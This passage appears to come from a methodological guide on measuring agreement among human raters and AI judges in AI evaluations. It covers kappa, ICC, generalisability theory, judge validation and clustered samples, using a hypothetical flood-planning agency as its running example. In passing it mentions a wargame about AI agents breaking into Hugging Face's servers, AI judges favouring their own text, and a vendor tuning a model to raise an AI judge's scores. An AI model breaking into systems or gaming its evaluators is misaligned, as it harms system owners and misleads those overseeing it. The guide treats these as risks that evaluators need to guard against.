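*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Evaluators compared each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The paper reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators and describes this as high reliability.

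The 94.4% figure applies only to that verdict, and the AI agents advanced between 0.8% and 2.5% of projects at the time. An evaluator who rejected every project without reading it would have matched the final verdicts at least 97.5% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues give no kappa, but we can estimate one by assuming that 94.4% is the share of cases in which two evaluators gave the same pass-or-fail verdict. They then disagreed on 5.6% of cases, so on average each evaluator passed a project that the other rejected in 2.8% of cases. If both passed a further 1.75%, the average pass rate of the six agents, each evaluator passed 4.55% in total. Chance agreement would then be 91.3% and kappa about 0.36. The estimate is sensitive to the joint pass rate. Kappa would be slightly below zero if that rate were zero, and 0.44 if it were 2.5%.

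The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables and chose one or called a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and the same correction for chance gives about 0.36. The evaluators may therefore have been about equally reliable at both tasks, despite the gap between 94.4% and 56.9%. Because raw agreement depends partly on chance, the 94.4% is also not directly comparable with the 71% agreement between human graders in OpenAI's GDPval.

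This barely weakens the main 2025 finding that AI agents failed nearly all of the projects. Many deliverables had glaring faults, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and evaluators are unlikely to have disagreed about those. The researchers also rechecked every pass, and two of them rejudged 50 random cases and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. But hardly any of the work was borderline, so the figure is weak evidence of how evaluators would judge such work.

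Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex. The pass rate has since risen a great deal. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for the best model in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The first gives no new agreement figure, and the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page listed the new scores alongside the old 94.4%. At a pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement is only about 52%, so evaluators who still agreed on 94.4% of verdicts would have an impressive kappa of 0.88. Agreement would have to be measured again to find out whether they do.

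### Harsh raters and lenient raters

Rubric scores need a different statistic, because a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) defines it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Its several versions differ mainly in whether they count a rater's severity as error.

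Suppose a lenient rater gives three plans 3, 4 and 5, and a harsh one gives the same plans 2, 3 and 4. The raters agree completely about which plan is best and by how much, but never give a plan the same score. The two main versions of the ICC treat this differently:

Consistency ICC = V_plan ÷ (V_plan + V_error)

Absolute-agreement ICC = V_plan ÷ (V_plan + V_rater + V_error)

The variance between the plans is 1, the variance between the raters is 0.5, and there is no other error. The consistency ICC is therefore 1, while the absolute-agreement ICC is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

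*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when consistency is appropriate and when absolute agreement is. Consistency is enough for picking out the highest and lowest items, but a fixed cutoff requires absolute agreement. The flood agency's main result is the difference between the average scores of AI and human plans, and every rater scores both kinds for the same problem. A harsh rater lowers both averages equally, so the agency needs consistency. If it also required every plan to average at least 3 before a duty officer could use it, a plan's approval might depend on whether the harsh rater scored it, and the agency would need absolute agreement too.

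Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating the intraclass correlation (ICC) for both consistency and absolute agreement, and reporting both whenever they differ, since a gap suggests that some raters are harsher than others. A report that gives only "ICC = 0.7" is hard to interpret because the ICC has several forms. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) covers six, and Koo and Li (2016) count ten in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. Readers need to know whether the figure measures consistency or absolute agreement, and whether it is for a single rater or the average of several, because the figure for the average is always higher if the raters agree at all.

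### How much averaging helps

The gain from averaging follows from the definition. When several raters score a plan, its real quality stays the same, so V_plan doesn't change. Their errors partly cancel out, and if the errors are independent, the error variance of an average of k raters is V_error ÷ k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R_k = V_plan ÷ (V_plan + V_error ÷ k)

Writing r for the reliability of one rater, this becomes the Spearman–Brown formula:

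R_k = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving it for k gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − R))

In the April 2026 study of diabetes advice by Guo and colleagues, three clinicians rated each answer for overall quality. The ICC was 0.272 for a single clinician and 0.529 for the average of three, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula: 3 × 0.272 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.53. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take 11 raters. The last column of the table applies this calculation to other results from the study.

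| Scores | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 9 |
| Overall quality | 0.272 | 0.529 | 11 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 0.254 | 36 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Overall quality, AI answers only | 0.154 | 0.354 | 22 |
| Overall quality, clinicians' answers only | 0.045 | 0.125 | 85 |

The clinicians agreed least about clinical accuracy, where a patient would most want them to agree. This may be partly because most answers were accurate. The AI's answers averaged 4.40 out of 5 for accuracy and the clinicians' answers averaged 3.84. When scores cluster near the top of the scale, there are few real differences between answers for raters to agree on.

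The clinicians agreed moderately when AI and human answers were mixed together, but the bottom two rows of the table show that they agreed much less when comparing AI answers with each other, and hardly at all when comparing answers their colleagues had written. Much of the ICC of 0.272 therefore probably comes from the difference between AI and human answers. The clinicians could usually tell which answers the AI had written, so a shared liking for its style would have raised the ICC just as agreement about quality would. Any study that compares AI plans with human ones should report agreement within each group of plans as well as overall.

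This doesn't negate the AI's lead of 0.78 points, because each side's average draws on 432 ratings, so much of the error in individual ratings cancels out. But the average of three clinicians' scores is weak evidence that one particular answer is more accurate than another.

Experts can agree much more closely than this. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers assessed medical guidelines for treating a group of blood-vessel diseases. The ICC averaged 0.73 for a single reviewer's ratings and 0.91 for all four reviewers' ratings combined. The reviewers' task may have been easier, though. The study also calculated a separate ICC for each guideline, so the figures don't show whether the reviewers would have ranked the guidelines in the same order.

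The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that new raters are as good as the existing ones and make independent mistakes. If the flood agency's raters all trained under the same chief engineer, adding eight more of his students would improve the scores by less than the formula predicts.

### How agreement can be negative

An ICC estimate can fall below zero, even though an ICC represents a share of variation. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) reported an ICC of −0.15. In the study, AI models planned and analysed a search for gene patterns that predict how lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy, each working both with and without a package of ready-made research procedures. Two experts scored all 21 outputs on a seven-point scale without knowing which had used the package.

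Analysts can't observe V_plan directly, so they estimate it by taking the variation between the plans' average scores and subtracting the part that rater error would produce on its own. If one plan gets 6 and 5 and another gets 5 and 6, both average 5.5, so the averages don't vary and the subtraction gives a negative estimate. Something similar happened in the study by Yao and colleagues, where the outputs had fairly similar averages but the two experts differed by 0.67 points on a typical output. The ICC for the average of both experts was −0.36, which is best read as a failure to find reliable differences between individual outputs.

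Outputs made with the package scored 5.50, against 5.11 without it. Yao and colleagues note that this 0.39 difference is smaller than the typical gap between the experts. That comparison slightly understates their result, because errors partly cancel over 21 outputs. The confidence interval is the better test, and it runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have made no difference. The researchers work for the company whose collection of procedures they were testing, and to their credit, they put the negative ICC in the abstract.

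Krippendorff's alpha can be negative even when raters agree almost completely. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far AI models recognised a user's growing delusions, day by day. Alpha was 0.76 overall but slightly negative for four of the models, even though the raters agreed about those four more than about any others. Those models never got past the first stage of recognition, and their behaviour varied so little that a few stray scores pushed alpha below zero. The flood agency should look at the scores themselves before acting on a low or negative figure.

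### Separating plans, problems, raters and error

An ordinary ICC counts all variation that isn't a difference between plans or raters as error. The flood agency can learn more from generalisability theory, which splits the variation among several sources and then predicts how reliable the scores would be with a different number of raters or problems. Testing organisations use it for exams. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, split the variation in essay scores into differences between writers, writing tasks and raters, separately for human and AI raters.

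For the flood test, the agency would treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + problem + plan + rater + remainder

A statistical program estimates how much each part varies. Suppose the results are these.

| Source | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Plans for some floods score higher whoever writes them | 0.03 | 10% |
| Plan | Some plans are better than others for the same flood | 0.08 | 27% |
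| Rater | Some raters are harsher | 0.03 | 10% |
| Remainder | Raters disagree about particular plans, or are inconsistent | 0.16 | 53% |

Only 27% of the variation is what the agency wanted to measure. An ordinary ICC across all 160 plans would count differences between easy and hard floods as differences between plans, raising it to 0.37 (0.11 ÷ 0.30). For plans written for the same flood, the ICC is only 0.30 (0.08 ÷ 0.27).

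Since the main comparison is between plans for the same problem, scored by the same raters, the agency can leave out the variation between problems and between raters. One rater then has a reliability of 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.16), or 0.33. Three raters together reach 0.60, and eight would reach 0.80. Each problem takes a rater 95 minutes, so using eight raters instead of three would raise the total rating time from 190 hours to about 507. The agency would need a reliability of 0.80 only to judge individual plans, for instance to decide which planner to promote. Three raters may be enough to estimate the average difference between the AI and the humans.

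The remaining 0.16 combines two effects that need different remedies. Raters may hold different opinions about a plan, or one rater may give the same plan a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday. The agency can separate these effects by having each rater score a few plans twice, some weeks apart.

A rater can score consistently and still disagree with other raters. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with artificial data in which three AI models score 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed very closely, with a median alpha of 0.93, but the reliability of a single score across other acceptable models and wordings was only 0.74. Five runs raised this to 0.78, while four scores spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. Likewise,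 a panel of three human experts who think alike resembles one expert asked three times.

To use generalisability theory, the agency must also decide whom the raters represent. If they are a sample of flood experts, their differences of opinion count as error, because another sample would have had different opinions. If the claim is only about how these twelve people judge the plans, their lasting differences of opinion no longer count as error. In Kishore's example, switching to the narrower claim is enough to raise the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The report can justify the higher figure only if it makes that narrower claim, which few buyers would care about.

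Estimates of these variances can be very rough when there are few raters. Kishore estimates the difference in severity between three models at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Twelve raters would narrow the interval considerably, but two or three are too few to reliably estimate how much experts in general differ in severity.

### What to do about low agreement

If agreement is low, the agency first has to find out why. It should start with each rater's average score and the ICC for each rubric dimension, though the raters' written reasons are often more useful than either.

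Low agreement sometimes comes from a single rater. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, three of the four raters agreed almost perfectly on the main scale, with weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95. (A weighted kappa counts a small difference between scores as less disagreement than a large one.) The fourth rater's agreement with them was only about 0.69, and that rater gave higher scores on average. Retraining such a rater on the practice plans may help if she has misunderstood the scale. But she may have noticed something the others missed, such as the road flooding at hour 28, so somebody should check the briefing before correcting her.

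Rewriting the scale is the better remedy when raters see the same things in a plan but score them differently. Suppose they all write that a plan "relies on volunteers to drive the buses", and one gives it a 2 for use of resources because volunteers may not turn up, while another gives it a 4 because they cost nothing. The rubric doesn't specify whether reliability or thrift matters more. Once the agency decides, it should test the new wording on practice plans, so that it can't tune the rubric to make the AI win or lose. The raters must then score every plan again on that dimension.

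Adding raters is the most expensive remedy, and it helps mainly when the disagreements have no pattern, with each rater scoring sometimes high and sometimes low. If the disagreements do have a pattern, the agency could spend hundreds of hours before finding out that more raters make little difference.

Finally, raters may understand the plan and the scale but disagree about what a good plan should achieve. Retraining them to agree would then mean telling some of them to change their values.

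### When experts disagree about values

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found what looks like this kind of disagreement among psychiatrists. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented messages in the voice of people with mental health problems. Their rubric had eight dimensions, each with a five-point scale and written descriptions. Although they had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand, the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. Jafari and colleagues follow a common convention in calling anything below 0.40 poor, but Guo and colleagues had called 0.272 fair.

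The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", or how clearly a reply acknowledged the AI's limits. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 on this dimension, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of them a 2. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide and hallucinations, where mistakes could do more harm, than about replies on attention disorders.

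Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as structured disagreement, in which some raters scored high when others scored low. The scores fit a simpler description, that raters C and A disagreed mostly about how good a reply had to be to earn a given score rather than about which replies were better. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, whatever the other raters thought of them.

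Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion could resolve such differences, because each psychiatrist was applying a coherent and defensible approach. They are probably right about what an AI owes a vulnerable user, but some of the disagreement looks fixable. The rubric could have asked separately whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, which is a factual question, and whether it handles its limits adequately. A and C would have agreed on the first question and disagreed openly on the second. The paper also describes 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and as the most harmful in another. If the psychiatrists were also unsure which was meant, some of their disagreement about harm has nothing to do with values. And since no psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, the study can't show how consistent each one was.

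Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose the flood agency's AI often proposes opening a sluice to flood farmland and spare the town, while the human planners usually try to protect both. Raters who put homes first score the AI's plans 0.6 points higher than the human plans, while raters who put farmers' livelihoods first score them 0.4 points lower.

| Raters who put homes first | Raters who put farms first | AI minus humans |
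|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | +0.27 |
| 6 | 6 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.07 |

The agency could change the winner by recruiting a different mix of experts. With six of each kind, it would report that the AI is slightly better, which none of its raters believes. Recruiting 100 raters in the same proportions would make the +0.10 figure more precise without making it more meaningful.

Making the raters reach a consensus is worse, because if each group of three had to talk until it agreed, every plan would have three identical scores and the ICC would be 1. If the agency kept only those final scores, nobody could recover the original disagreement. Jafari and colleagues warn that long training sessions can also produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

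The agency should report the two groups' results separately, with the raters' reasons. It should ask the raters to state their priorities before they see any plans, so that they can't choose a principle to suit the plan they like. Jafari and colleagues recommend this too, and suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs more careful human review. The agency could, for example, send any plan the raters strongly disagree about to a senior officer.

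The raters aren't really the right people to decide whether to sacrifice farmland to save homes. If the elected officials responsible for the agency set the priority and the briefing includes it, even raters who disagree with it can judge whether a plan achieves it. The agency shouldn't let the mix of raters determine its policy by accident.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Raters who share a bias will agree more because of it. In the flood agency's figures, the variance between plans is 0.08, the remainder is 0.16 and one rater has a reliability of 0.33. If all twelve raters unconsciously rewarded long plans, and this added 0.05 to the variance between plans, the statistics couldn't separate that addition from real differences in quality. The reliability would rise to 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.16), or 0.45, even though the scores had become a worse measure of quality.

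Kishore built a bias of this kind into the artificial data. For every 9.5 extra words in a text, the AI models' scores rose by 0.23 points more than the human scores did. The AI scores still had excellent results on the usual checks, with a reliability of 0.93, a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, and almost the same average as the human scores. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of each text.

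That check worked because the human raters in the example didn't share the bias. The flood agency has no unbiased scores to compare with, and long plans may really be better on average. It can still test its raters with pairs of plans that differ in one known way. For example, it could copy five old plans, add two pages of empty but confident prose to each copy, and have different raters score the originals and the padded copies. If the padded copies get higher scores, the raters are rewarding length.

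A study can also give raters copies of plans with a serious but inconspicuous fault added, such as the same pumping crew assigned to two places at once. If all three raters of a faulty copy give it a 4 for use of resources, they agree perfectly on the wrong score.

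## Using AI judges alongside human raters

The flood agency's human raters take 190 hours to score its 160 plans, and the agency would have to pay for much of that time again whenever the vendor released a new version. An AI judge, a model that scores or ranks plans in place of a human rater, could read all 160 far faster and more cheaply. It could also read every pair of plans in both orders, which nobody would ask an expert to do.

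Benchmark builders face the same pressure. In the European test of executive questions, a rater took about five hours to read six models' answers to one question, and the whole test took more than 4,000 hours. Arnal and colleagues expect to find it harder to add newer models as they lose access to the original experts.

### Checking a judge against the panel

The usual way to check an AI judge is to have it and several human raters assess the same work, then compare how often it agrees with the humans to how often they agree with one another. The two rates should be about the same. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a model to compare two pieces of work as an expert would. The model agreed with human graders 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the graders themselves.

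The difference looks bigger when corrected for chance. If chance agreement was 50%, the automated grader did 16 points better than chance and the experts did 21 points better, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three-quarters of the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues also could not provide automated results for all 220 public tasks because of the grader's limitations.

An agreement rate also doesn't show which side the disagreements favour. Suppose the flood agency's AI judge disagrees with the human raters on 34% of the 480 comparisons, or about 163. If half of those disagreements favour the AI's plans, the win rate stays the same. If two-thirds do, the AI's plans gain a net 54 wins and their win rate rises by 11 percentage points.

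Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a stricter check for whether an AI may replace human raters. The analyst leaves out one rater at a time and compares both that rater and the AI judge with the other raters. For example, three raters might give a plan 5, 3 and 3, while the judge gives it 3. With the first rater left out, the judge matches the other two exactly and the first rater is two points off, so the judge wins on that plan. A tie counts as a win for both.

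The analyst repeats this for every plan the rater scored and compares the two shares of wins. Because human raters cost more, the judge's share can be somewhat lower. Calderon and colleagues suggest allowing a gap of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge counts as beating a rater if a statistical test shows that it falls short by less than this gap, and it passes overall if it beats at least half of the raters.

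Each flood rater scores 40 plans. Suppose the judge is closer to the other raters on 15 of them, the left-out rater is closer on 17, and they tie on eight. Counting ties as wins for both, the judge wins 57.5% and the rater wins 62.5%. The judge is five points behind, which is within the allowance of 20. But with 40 plans the standard error is about 14 points, too large to rule out a shortfall of 20. The judge would need about 100 plans with the same proportions to rule that out and so beat this rater.

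A judge can also score close to the human raters without being able to tell good plans from bad ones. In the flood agency's estimates, the total variance is 0.30, of which raters' severity accounts for 0.03 and the residual for 0.16. Two raters' scores for the same plan therefore have an average squared difference of 0.38 (2 × 0.19). A judge that gave every plan the overall average would have an average squared difference of only 0.30 from a rater's score, so it would be closer to the experts than they are to one another. The agency should try any check it plans to use on such a judge, and choose another check if the judge passes.

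### Close agreement and stretched scores

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench*, found close agreement between an AI judge and people on consulting cases. AI agents worked through cases from MBA casebooks, asking an AI interviewer for missing facts before recommending what the client should do. The judge scored the interview transcript from 0 to 10 on structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication.

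Three people also scored each of 500 transcripts, using the same case text and rubric as the judge. The judge's overall scores correlated at 0.887 with the average human score, and 85% were within one point of it. In an earlier check on 20 cases, the correlation was 0.71, and people scored lower than the judge, especially on quantitative reasoning and communication. Rewording the instructions to the interviewer or the judge changed the overall score by at most 0.12 points.

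The human raters in this study also agreed closely with one another. The ICC for the average of three raters' scores was 0.892, which implies about 0.73 for a single rater. In the European study, two experts' rubric scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29. The consulting transcripts were probably easier to tell apart, which would help an AI judge as much as a human one. All 500 transcripts came from AI agents, so the check can't show whether the judge would favour an AI's work over a person's.

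Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro score their full set of answers with the same rubric and checklists as the experts.

| Model | Rubric, humans | Rubric, AI judge | Checklist, humans | Checklist, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Gap between first and third rows | 1.10 | 1.82 | 24.1 points | 33.8 points |

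The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the humans, but exaggerated the gaps between their scores. On the checklist, it nearly tripled Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, from 3.5 points to 9.9. This would be a problem for the flood agency, whose margin is in rubric points. If the AI's plans were 0.15 points worse than the planners', which the agency would tolerate, a judge that exaggerated gaps in this way could score the deficit at about 0.25, and the AI would fail.

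The judge's rankings also correlated better with those of individual experts (0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' rankings did with one another (0.34 to 0.43). These correlations depend only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scale doesn't change, yet Arnal and colleagues call the result an artefact of the exaggerated scores.

A more likely explanation is that the judge's scores contain less random error. One flood rater has a reliability of 0.33, so two raters' scores will correlate at about 0.33. To match that correlation with a single rater, a judge with no random error needs to correlate at only 0.58 with the panel's shared opinion, since 0.58 × √0.33 is 0.33. So a judge can agree with each expert better than another expert would and still miss much of what the experts as a group value.

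Scores can also be too close together to separate good answers from excellent ones. In a 2025 fertility-medicine study, nearly every answer scored at the top of the scale. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with an expert's, don't solve this problem. On a subset of the European questions, one such measure, BLEU, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, while human raters ranked it third.

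### How much freedom to give the judge

Most research on AI judges compares models or rubric wordings, but *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) varied how much discretion the judge had, using methods wargamers developed for umpires. In the 1820s, umpires resolved moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still use both approaches.

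The experiment used 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, the umpire turned them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether it succeeded. Epstein had different umpires rule on the same actions but kept the original die rolls, so any change in outcome came from the umpire.

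In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance of success. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so a roll of 10 became 12 and the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely, it set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

| Method | Who sets the target | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change on a re-run |
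|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | None | None |
| Semi-rigid | One AI judge, adjusting the rulebook's ruling and giving reasons | About 5% | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini) |
| Free | One AI judge alone | 10% to 12% | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini) |
| Panel | The median of four AI judges from different developers | 11% | Not measured |

The choice of model mattered less than how freely the judge could rule. When both judges ruled freely, replacing Opus 5 with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes, but the judges' own inconsistency would account for changes in 14.7%. Under the semi-rigid method, the replacement changed 7.7% of outcomes, and inconsistency would account for 4.4%. That leaves about three percentage points under each method for the difference between the models, which Epstein says nine games are too few to confirm.

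The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 outcomes changed from failure to success and 16 changed the other way. Such changes mattered more for findings based on few rulings. The exercise's finding about whether a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work was based on 15 rulings, and it changed under four of the six AI adjudicators and in every re-run. A finding based on 190 rulings stayed the same in every adjudicator's first run and changed in one game of one re-run.

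The panel's answers did not help identify which rulings were unreliable. Its members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Rulings on which they disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's than those on which they nearly agreed.

Epstein's study measures stability rather than correctness, because the actions had no known correct outcomes and no human umpires ruled on them. The rulebook is perfectly stable, but it uses the player's stated odds unadjusted, so a boastful player always gets an easier target. A judge that starts from the rulebook's number was bound to vary less than one that doesn't, and the experiment shows only how much less. Epstein hasn't yet tested whether scoring with a rubric behaves the same way. The percentages would probably be different for rubric scores, because a judge can change the target without changing the outcome of a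 die roll.

The flood agency can still use the idea. Epstein considers the common arrangement, where the judge gets a rubric and picks a score, closest to free ruling. The agency could instead calculate a starting score from each problem's checklist and let the judge change it by at most one point, with a written reason. It should run the judge at least twice on every plan and check that the steadier scores still match the human ones, since a poor checklist would pull every score in the wrong direction.

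Epstein also proposes that evaluations publish an adjudication statement. It would give the method, the exact model and settings, the rubric, agreement between judges, the judge's share of the score, any human audit, the number of rulings behind each conclusion, and how many rulings change on a re-run. Epstein includes such a statement and concedes in it that the study didn't record the models' exact versions or settings and had no human audit.

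### When an AI judges an AI's work

AI models tend to rate their own text above other text of the same quality. Epstein cites research finding that this self-preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own writing. The flood agency should therefore use a judge from a different developer than the model behind the planning system.

The agency should also ask whether the flood vendor uses an AI judge to choose between drafts. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. If the vendor does something similar and the agency scores the plans with a similar judge, the scores will be inflated because the vendor has already selected plans that such a judge rates highly.

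A judge model from a different developer may still miss the same things as the planning AI if both learned from similar text. In the agency's example, critical failures occur in 15% of the AI's plans and 3.75% of the human planners' plans. Suppose the judge catches 40% of the AI's failures and 70% of the planners'. The measured rates would then be 6% for the AI and 2.6% for the planners. The gap would appear to be 3.4 points instead of 11.25, and the AI would pass a gate that allows a gap of five points.

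King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took several precautions against these biases. They compared well-paid outside experts' reviews of 124 unpublished academic papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human standard was high, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated their human review as high or very high quality. GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer than Claude, compared each of the 134 human reviews with Claude's review of the same paper. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

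EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of 134 pairs (99%). In the other two, its choice depended on the order of the reviews. This could mean that the AI's reviews were better or that GPT-5.5 favours AI prose. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, judged ten pairs each and chose the AI's review 26 times out of 30 (87%). The agreement between the editors and GPT-5.5 proves little, because a judge that always picked the AI's review without reading it would also have matched the editors 26 times.

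Other checks are more convincing. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI kept its advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and when they compared only reviews of similar length. An audit of the reviews' claims about the papers marked 5.5% of the AI's assessments as errors (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% of the human reviewers' (152 of 956).

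The judging also had weaknesses. The editors hadn't read the papers, and GPT-5.5 based its main ranking on the reviews alone. GPT-5.5 reached nearly the same result when it later checked its ranking with the full papers, but the editors did not do a second round with the papers. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, suspects that the editors also lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. He objects that an AI generated the dimensions for comparing reviews and that nobody checked them against dimensions chosen by people. However, Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, says the dimensions were the review service's own seven areas and GPT-5.5 decided only which ones applied to each paper.

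Human judges have also found smaller gaps between AI and human reviewers. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each point in a review separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This doesn't contradict the Harvard result, because it compared an older model with a stronger human baseline. The AI's reviews in the Harvard study were probably better on average, but 99% may well overstate how often experts who had read the papers would prefer them.

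### Dividing the work at the flood agency

The agency's claim is about how expert raters score the plans, so only their scores should count towards the main result. The raters shouldn't see the AI judge's scores, or each other's, before giving their own.

Ordinary software can check some things, such as whether a plan uses a crew in two places at once or sends a bus along the road after hour 28. Epstein recommends separating these checks from matters of judgement and stating how much of the final score the judge controls. If the judge controls 15% of the score, replacing the judge can't change the total by more than 15 points out of 100.

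After the raters finish, the AI judge can read all 160 plans for critical failures they missed. A person then checks each of the judge's flags against the briefing, as with the raters' flags. The judge can add flags but not remove any. Only 15 plans have critical failures, so a few wrong rulings could change whether the AI planner passes the gate.

The AI judge can save the most time when version 5 of the planning system arrives. The judge can score the new plans and the old human plans for all 40 problems, while human raters score the plans for ten problems chosen at random. That takes the human raters 47.5 hours instead of 190.

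The agency can use those ten problems to correct the judge's scores. Suppose version 5 leads the planners on the ten problems by 0.30 points in the judge's scores and by 0.12 in the human raters' scores. The judge has overstated the lead by 0.18. If its scores give a lead of 0.26 on all 40 problems, the corrected lead is 0.08. Ten problems give only a rough correction, so if the corrected lead is near the margin, the human raters need to score the other 30 as well. The agency should also withhold the judge's instructions and scores from the vendor, who could otherwise tune version 6 to raise its scores from the judge.

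## How many plans are needed and how to analyse the scores

The flood agency's 480 comparisons come from only 40 problems. Each problem supplies 12 comparisons (four pairs of plans, each judged by three raters), and those 12 tend to have similar results. If the AI happens to write a strong plan for the town with the hospital, for example, that one plan can win six comparisons. If the AI's plans win 60% of the 480 comparisons, treating them as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%, which would make the AI's lead look more certain than it is.

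Statisticians express this similarity as a correlation within each problem, ρ. They use it to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per problem, which is 12. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3, or 4.3, so the 480 comparisons carry about as much information as 112 independent ones. The interval widens to about 51% to 69%. If ρ were 0.4, the interval would include 50%, and the agency could no longer say that raters prefer the AI's plans.

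The correction can be just as large in real data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Adjusting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance.

The formula also shows that the agency would gain more from adding problems than from adding raters. Doubling the raters per problem would give it 960 comparisons but raise the effective number only from 112 to 122, while doubling the problems would raise it to 223. If all the judgements on each problem were identical, the effective sample would be just the number of problems. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients who share a medical practice.

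A simple way to get a reliable interval is to resample whole problems. The analyst draws 40 problems at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all 12 comparisons for each, and recalculates the win rate. After repeating this several thousand times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the win rates as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps reworded versions of the same question together in the same way.

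### Problems, planners and raters in one model

Resampling problems doesn't deal with the raters. Each of them makes 40 comparisons, and a rater who likes the AI's style will favour it on all ten of her problems. The planners raise a similar difficulty, because each wrote four of the human plans. A mixed model handles all three kinds of clustering together. For the rubric scores, it might be:

score = overall average + AI's lead (for AI plans only) + problem + planner + rater + remainder

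The AI's lead, the one number the agency wants to know, is a fixed effect. Problems, planners and raters are random effects, meaning the model treats them as samples from all the floods, planners and experts the agency could have used. The model should also let the AI's lead vary between problems and between raters.

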